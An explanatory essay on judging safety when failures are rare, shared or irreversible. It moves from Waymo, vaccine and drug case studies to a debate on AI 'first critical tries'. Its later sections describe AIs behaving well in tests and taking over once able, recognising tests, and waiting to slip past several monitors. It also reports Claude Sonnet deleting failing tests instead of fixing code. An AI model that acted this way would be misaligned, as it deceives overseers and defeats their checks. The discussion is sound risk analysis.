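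A trial with 100 cars would not reveal this problem, no matter how long it ran. A test of a single car at a dark signal would not reveal it either, because each car was doing what its designers intended. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

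Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation. It also means the cars will cross more junctions without confirmation, so Waymo needs evidence that the confirmations rarely prevented mistakes.

### When everything fails together

The blackout was a common-cause failure, as was the shutdown of both Ariane 5 guidance units. Such failures affect how an assessor should count exposure. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the cars get stuck independently, the city has about one stuck car a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If they instead get stuck only in blackouts, which happen once in 1,000 days on average and stop the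 whole fleet, the failure rate per car is the same, but all 1,000 cars get stuck at once.

A trial of 100 cars over ten days covers 1,000 car-days, which gives a 63 percent chance of at least one independent failure but only a 1 percent chance of a blackout. Adding cars would not raise the chance of a blackout, because the trial would still last only ten days. For the same reason, 7,000 crossings on one Saturday are good evidence about how a car handles a dark signal, but they count as only one trial of a city-wide blackout.

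Waiting for enough blackouts would take decades, so the company has to create the conditions itself. It could simulate a blackout with the planned number of cars and measure how long the cars wait for a reply. It could also work out the limit in advance, as in the example above, and keep the fleet below it.

### RotaShield

Even a well-run trial can end before anyone can tell whether a treatment causes a rare harm. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 in the comparison group developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. If the vaccine did not affect the risk, the chance of at least five of the six cases falling in the larger, vaccinated group would still be 39 percent. Regulators licensed RotaShield in August 1998 with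 intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and official advisers asked for monitoring.

By July 7, 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine, and the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, which did not look alarming. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US public health agency CDC, calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. Of the reported cases it could compare with this figure, only 11 had begun within that week.

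But doctors don't report every case, so the true number was probably higher. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose. That could partly reflect which cases doctors chose to report, so the CDC turned to sources that had both hospital records of cases and figures for doses. In Minnesota and at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California, the rate in the week after a dose was about six times New York's normal rate. The numbers were still small, and the interval for Kaiser's comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children ran from a slight reduction in risk to a 50-fold increase.

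On July 16, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine without waiting for proof that it caused intussusception. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) reports that later studies found the risk of intussusception was 30 to 37 times normal three to seven days after the first dose. Across all doses, the vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants.

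RotaShield's harm was fairly easy to detect because it was distinctive, came soon after the dose and was not extremely rare. Oral polio vaccine, by comparison, paralysed one person for every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, according to Iskander and colleagues. At that rate, 1.5 million doses of RotaShield would have produced one or two cases. The halt also came too late for many of the infants. All 15 in the first reports recovered, but eight needed surgery to free the bowel and one lost 18 centimetres of it.

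### What the reports leave out

About half of RotaShield's cases went unreported, which is better than usual. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with more thorough counts. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. At those rates, ten reports could mean anywhere from about 56 to 500 cases.

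Doctors can fail to report even dramatic drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that makes large areas of skin die and peel off. Only 4 percent of them were reported to the national monitoring programme.

Reports also usually come without an exposure count, the same gap that IIHS criticised in the federal crash data. A drug with 1,000 reports and ten million users has one report per 10,000 people, whereas a drug with 100 reports and 100,000 users has one per 1,000. Someone who saw only the number of reports would probably worry more about the first drug, even though the second has the higher reporting rate. The FDA warns that its reports can't be used to work out how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market affect how many reports it receives.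 After the CDC's warning about RotaShield, the number of reports rose from 15 to 112 by the end of the year, even though vaccination had stopped.

An assessor can use reports to decide where to look, as the CDC did, but needs health records or a trial to estimate a rate. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. If each case has a 6 percent chance of being reported by a doctor, independently of the others, there is a 54 percent chance that ten cases will produce no reports.

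### Rofecoxib

Reporting systems are worst at detecting harms that are already common. Many older people took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, for arthritis. Heart attacks are common among older people, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller. More than 80 million people took the drug between 1999 and 2004, when its manufacturer withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes.

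The VIGOR trial had given a clear warning in 2000. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen, an older painkiller. The accepted explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but sales continued until APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, confirmed the danger in September 2004.

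Evidence from trials completed by the end of 2000 already counted against the naproxen explanation. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined those trials and found 2.3 times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with the alternatives (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.3). The choice of comparison drug made little difference to the result. In other studies, naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent, which would make a harmless drug look 1.2 times as dangerous as naproxen, but VIGOR had found a fivefold difference. The paper concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

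Health records might also have revealed the problem. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched British family doctors' records for patients who had taken the drug and then suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Using data from the drug's first two years, they found a link between rofecoxib and these events when they compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods. They needed three years of data to find it when they compared the patients with other people who had taken rofecoxib.

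The two-year result may be too optimistic. Use of a new drug grows over time, so patients are more likely to be taking it in recent months than in earlier ones, even if it does no harm. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator would have had to search thousands of combinations and would have found many false alarms. Still, even if detection had taken three years, the warning would have come in 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal.

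In the British data, the risk was clearly higher only in patients who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months. A six-week trial would therefore have revealed little of the harm, however many patients took part.

### How often problems surface later

New safety information often emerges after a drug is approved. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32 percent) were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or were the subject of an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, far longer than most of the pre-approval trials had lasted.

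Most of these events didn't mean approval had been a mistake. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and a new warning can make a useful drug safer by telling doctors who should avoid it. But for about a third of new drugs, the trials had missed something that the FDA later thought doctors or patients needed to know.

Drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence through its accelerated process had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, although that count includes less serious label changes. Approving a drug on less evidence can still be right for patients with few other options, provided that someone keeps collecting evidence afterwards.

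### Deciding in advance when to stop

The naproxen explanation shows why a company should choose its stopping rule before it sees the results. Once the results look worrying, someone will usually find a harmless explanation, and sometimes it will be right. A rule written beforehand puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

The right threshold for halting a release depends on how often the harm happens anyway. In a first trial with healthy volunteers, one serious reaction is enough to stop dosing, since healthy people rarely fall seriously ill by chance. Computers often crash for unrelated reasons, so a software company needs a higher threshold. Suppose one computer in 1,000 crashes on a normal day, and a company installs an update on 10,000 computers and watches them for a day. It should expect ten crashes even if the update is harmless. If it halts the release at 17 or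 more, it has a 3 percent chance of halting a harmless update and a 78 percent chance of catching one that doubles the crash rate. With 20,000 computers and a threshold of 30, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2 percent and the chance of catching the harmful update rises to 96 percent.

RotaShield's successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each had to pass a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for RotaTeq's manufacturer, Merck, describe the rules for RotaTeq's trial in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. Half the infants received the vaccine and half a placebo, so if the vaccine was harmless, each case of intussusception was equally likely to occur in either group. An independent board learned which group each new case belonged to and could stop the trial if the split became too uneven. Six cases among vaccinated infants and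 none on placebo would have met the rule's 95 percent criterion, as would eight against one or ten against two.

This rule could easily have missed a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield. One extra case per 10,000 infants would have raised the risk by only about 70 percent over the whole period in which the researchers expected to count cases. They therefore added a second rule, which compared vaccine cases in the first week after a dose with placebo cases over six weeks. Under this rule, three vaccine cases against one placebo case would have been enough to stop the trial. In simulations, the two rules together had an 85 to 91 percent chance of stopping the trial if the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, and a 6 percent chance if it was harmless.

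The board checked the boundaries after every case, and each check added a chance of a false alarm. Heyse and colleagues chose not to loosen the boundaries to compensate, because they would rather risk losing a safe vaccine than continue with a harmful one. A software company that checks its crash figures every hour faces the same choice.

Under the trial's rule for success, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for the relative risk had to be ten or less at the end. This was stricter than it sounds, because with only about eight cases expected, the vaccine group could have no more than four of them. Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the criterion, so the researchers enrolled 10,000 more, as the plan allowed, and the vaccine then passed. A conventional trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

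All of this depended on the researchers not missing cases. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and a committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine judged every suspected case. The researchers lost track of fewer than one infant in 1,000.

Studies after approval still found a small risk of intussusception. According to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, RotaTeq and Rotarix cause about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in several countries, including the US. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had about 0.4 to 2 extra cases, too few to detect.

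Whether to halt a release after finding a harm depends on how that harm compares with the benefits. One to six extra cases per 100,000 infants comes to 40 to 240 bowel obstructions a year in a country with four million annual births, while rotavirus hospitalized about 50,000 American children a year before vaccination. Health authorities kept both vaccines in use. The same comparison makes RotaShield's withdrawal harder to judge. Its risk would have meant roughly 360 to 800 extra obstructions a year in the US, where rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children annually. But rotavirus killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide, and for many of them RotaShield might have been much safer than waiting years for its successors.

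## When the first serious failure cannot be repaired

A staged release depends on people being able to learn from an early failure and repair the damage. In some projects, engineers can test only in conditions where a failure does limited harm, and the first serious failure in deployment cannot be repaired.

In a comment on AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes critical tries from first tries. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. It is a first try to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything people have tried before. Sending astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have returned safely is critical but hardly a first try. Launching a new rocket with nobody on board is a first try but usually not critical,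 because the company can build another if it fails.

Even a critical first try may be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. An assessor has to estimate the likelihood of failure without having observed a real one.

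### Rockets and space probes

New rockets often fail on their first flight, especially if the company is new too. The first orbital launches by SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Firefly, Relativity, ABL and Isar Aerospace all failed. Blue Origin reached orbit on its first attempt in 2025, after years of shorter flights to the edge of space. NASA's Space Launch System also succeeded on its first flight in 2022, using main engines that had already flown on the space shuttle. Experienced developers can still fail, as Japan's H3 did on its first flight in 2023. These are well-known cases and not a full count, so they don't give a reliable failure rate.

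Cubesats, small satellites that universities often build from standard parts, have a similar record. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay estimates that until about 2009, half of them never made contact or went silent within days. The commenter estimates that the failure rate later fell to about 20 percent, partly because teams could buy parts that had already flown.

The two Moon rockets of the 1960s suggest how much ground testing can contribute. NASA fired each stage of the Saturn V on the ground, and the rocket worked on its first flight in 1967. The builders of the Soviet N-1 never fired its complete 30-engine first stage before launch, and all four of its flights failed.

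Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 had rehearsed the mission down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Carlsmith uses the landing as an example of how people get complex things right the first time, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

Engineers can't always rehearse so closely. The Parker Solar Probe had to work the first time it flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere, in 2021, and no laboratory could fully reproduce those conditions. Engineers could test the probe's parts against heat and radiation on the ground, and they understood the physics well enough to predict each test's result. A result that differed from the prediction would have revealed a misunderstanding. They could also write down exactly what each part had to do, such as how often a sensor must take a measurement and how large its error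 may be.

Understanding a system well may not be enough to prevent failure. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. As Yudkowsky recounts, the best guess is that vapours from the fuel and the oxidiser leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but a ground test couldn't reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

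Engineers can repair a deployed system only while the means of repair still works. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had operated on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

### Yudkowsky's 24 changes

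Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he listed problems he thought researchers were not on course to solve in time for "the first critical try". He argued that developers can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but what they learn has to hold for AIs strong enough to do so.

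He gave a worked example in August 2025, in a discussion of *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject that he wrote with five others. Suppose 24 things change between the AIs that developers can safely test and the AIs that could kill everyone. The developers have already noticed twelve of the changes, in some form, in earlier systems. They imagine six more in advance and deliberately produce them in tests. The remaining six surprise them. Two-thirds of the developers' solutions still work after those six changes, but the other third fail, and everyone dies as a result.

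The changes he has in mind include AIs becoming smarter than any one person and then smarter than all of humanity, writing their own successors, and gaining options they never had in training. He compares the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars. The person may not have changed at all, but they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

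Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty would remain even if progress were slow. A city that raises a dragon may have years to study it while it is small. But at some point the dragon can defeat the city's army, and what the city learned earlier has to still be true of the larger dragon.

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers won't learn enough from experiments on weaker systems, because they understand their systems far less well than NASA understood a space probe. He accepts that such experiments can help, as earlier missions and ground tests helped NASA get the Mars Observer almost to Mars. He adds that good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed partly by refusing projects they don't understand. An aerospace engineer, for example, would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops ageing. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies should likewise not try to build superintelligence with anything like present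 methods.

### The feature that matters

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered Yudkowsky in the discussion of *The Problem*. He accepts that developers can't test safety measures in the exact conditions where they matter most, but thinks this proves little by itself. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. Someone who predicts failure has to say which difference between the two settings would cause it.

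Shlegeris thinks it matters most whether the AI is acting against its testers. An AI that wants power has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop when it could win, so its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety. He calls it foolish to assume that AIs will remain harmless as people give them more power just because they have been harmless so far. If the AI isn't working against anyone, though, he sees much less reason to expect things to go wrong when it becomes able to take over. He therefore wants developers to establish that their AIs are not adversaries before those AIs are able to take over.

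This reply makes the problem more specific and more tractable, because researchers can look for signs of hostile planning in systems that are still weak. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who also expects failures that involve no hostile intent, like the loss of the Mars Observer.

### How many things change at once

Shlegeris sees no reason to expect two dozen changes at the same moment, since machine learning doesn't normally have so many large jumps. But he also doesn't expect the transition to be easy, or things to break only one at a time. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could pass several important thresholds close together, particularly if they speed up AI research.

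The number of surprises matters less than how likely each one is to be fatal. If Yudkowsky's six unforeseen changes each have an independent one in three chance of defeating the safeguards, the chance of surviving all six is 9 percent. If the risk from each is one in 100, the chance of surviving all six is 94 percent. Yudkowsky chose his figures to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real ones.

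Developers could gather some evidence by recording how often safeguards from one model still work on the next before anyone adjusts them. Suppose they worked in each of the last ten upgrades. At 95 percent confidence, the chance of failure at the next upgrade could still be as high as 26 percent. And none of those ten upgrades would have produced an AI that could take over, so the record would not include the change Yudkowsky worries about most.

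There may also be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects several generations of AI, each helping to build the next, and any of them could go wrong. If each of two tries had a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 percent. To keep the total risk of five tries below 1 percent, each would need a risk of about one in 500. By the rule of three, showing a risk that low through testing alone would take 1,500 real tries without a failure.

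Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI companies lose control at 80 or 90 percent if they continue with their present plans. He bases this estimate on competition, secrecy, over-optimism and poor understanding of AI, as well as the basic difficulty of a critical first try. It is a personal judgement, and he says he has no good way to calculate it.

### Whether weaker systems are informative

Carlsmith emphasises that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. For example, developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and study what led to it. He distinguishes the claim that there is a first critical try from the claim that people can't learn enough from safer cases beforehand, and he thinks the second claim needs its own argument.

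Whether such failures appear early depends on whether AIs start to want power before they are good at getting it. If they do, Shlegeris argues, researchers can test ways to prevent this on AIs that are still bad at hiding it. He sees no particular reason why methods that work on those AIs should suddenly stop working just when an AI becomes able to take over. *The Problem* argues instead that many of the difficulties with superintelligence don't naturally appear in systems weak enough to be safe.

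Gradual steps help only if an early step reveals something about a later one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project relied on calculations instead. Chemical engineers can use calorimetry and the theory of heat balance to extrapolate from small tests to a full-sized reactor, but AI developers do not yet have a comparable theory for predicting which results from a weak model will hold for a strong one.

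An AI's patience also affects how likely people are to get a warning. An AI that acts as soon as it has a 10 percent chance of success will fail nine times out of ten, and people can learn from the failure. It might act that early because it expects a more capable AI with different aims to replace it. An AI that waits until it has a 95 percent chance will fail, and so give people a warning, only one time in 20.

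People may also waste a warning, as they did with the Therac-20's blown fuses. One commenter on the essay fears that the first attempts will look ridiculous, and that companies will treat them as ordinary security problems and fix only the security. Yudkowsky argues that something like this is already happening, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of correcting the code, and nobody paused the development of more capable models to solve the problem first. Shlegeris replied that he was discussing what opportunity gradual progress would create, not whether companies would use it well.

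Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, describes the disagreement as one of degree. He accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects preparation with weaker AIs to reduce the risk substantially. That preparation includes doing safety research on those systems, making the world harder to attack, and getting the AIs to do useful research themselves. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem* estimated that three years with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about three times less likely. Lawfare's discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question.

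### Whether realistic trials are possible

Another participant in the 2025 discussion restated Yudkowsky's argument using the example of a satellite with two modes that run largely different software. Engineers can test it only in "test mode" and launch it only in "launch mode". They could fix every fault they found in testing and still know little about what the satellite would do in orbit, because the tests would be informative about launch mode only where the two modes share software.

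Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison with a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and becomes 0 only when astronauts are on board. Many other calculations depend on this variable, and the engineers can't read the code. An ordinary capsule can't tell a dummy from an astronaut of the same weight, but models can sometimes recognise a test, so an AI might behave differently in deployment than in tests even if nobody designed it to.

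Developers could try to give an AI a fake opportunity to take over that it can't distinguish from a real one. If they succeeded, the AI would have to treat both in the same way, so its behaviour in the trial would be good evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. The participant who proposed the satellite comparison calls this reply valid but not sound, because the conclusion would follow but developers probably can't build such a trial for a superintelligence. They would have to imitate a whole world in which the AI has real power, well enough to convince a mind better than ours at spotting mistakes. Trials of weaker AIs are easier to build, but the assessor still has to argue that the results carry over to a superintelligence.

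Reading an AI's internal activity might reveal its intentions even if tests don't perfectly imitate deployment. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in this, because it could expose a problem before the AI acts. Another objected that a company might find the problem and continue anyway for fear that a competitor would catch up, which better tests would not prevent.

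### Safeguards that need not all work

In Yudkowsky's example, everyone dies if a third of the solutions fail. Another participant objected that developers should build safeguards so that any one of them is enough. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of hostile plans, and any of them can trigger a shutdown, the AI has to get past every monitor.

The chance of success can depend heavily on how many safeguards must hold and whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three safeguards has a two in three chance of surviving the changes between testing and deployment. If they fail independently, the chance of success is 30 percent when safety needs all three and 96 percent when one is enough. If they share a weakness, so that they all hold or fail together, the chance is 67 percent in either case.

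Independent safeguards are hard to build against an intelligent opponent. The two guidance units on Ariane 5 shut down together because they ran the same software. Monitors built from similar AI models could also share a blind spot, and an AI that knew about all the monitors could wait to act until it had a way past each one. The shutdown also has to work after the AI has begun to act, whereas Viking's antenna could no longer receive a correction after the faulty command.

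Safeguards can also make a try less critical. Carlsmith wants to prevent AIs from ever gaining what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. He distinguishes four versions:

| Which AIs could take over | What they would have to do | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | Try to take over alone | Best addressed by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI |
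| Several that can coordinate | Agree to act together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to hold others in check |
| Several that act separately within a short time | All seek power at nearly the same time | Harder still, because cutting their communication isn't enough |
| Several that act separately over a long time | All seek power at some point | Easier than over a short time, because people can correct one case before the next |

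Distributing power among many AIs could therefore remove the danger from any single one while leaving a danger from all of them together. Even if the AIs didn't communicate, a war or seeing one AI rebel could give many of them a reason to act in the same week, just as the blackout in San Francisco affected many Waymo cars at once.

### When a model is safe because it is weak

A review from October 2026 shows how this dispute affects an actual safety case. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims the company didn't intend) was low as of July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because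 of safeguards or training in good behaviour.

Limited capability can be a good reason to accept a model now. Even a model with bad aims can't carry out a plan that is beyond its abilities, and developers can test those abilities without giving it a real chance to do harm, although they have to check that it isn't hiding them. Because this argument holds only while the limits last, a company that relies on it should say in advance which abilities would invalidate it, and test for them well before a model is likely to have them. Once a model has them, the company would have to show that the model has no wish to cause catastrophic harm or that the safeguards would stop it.
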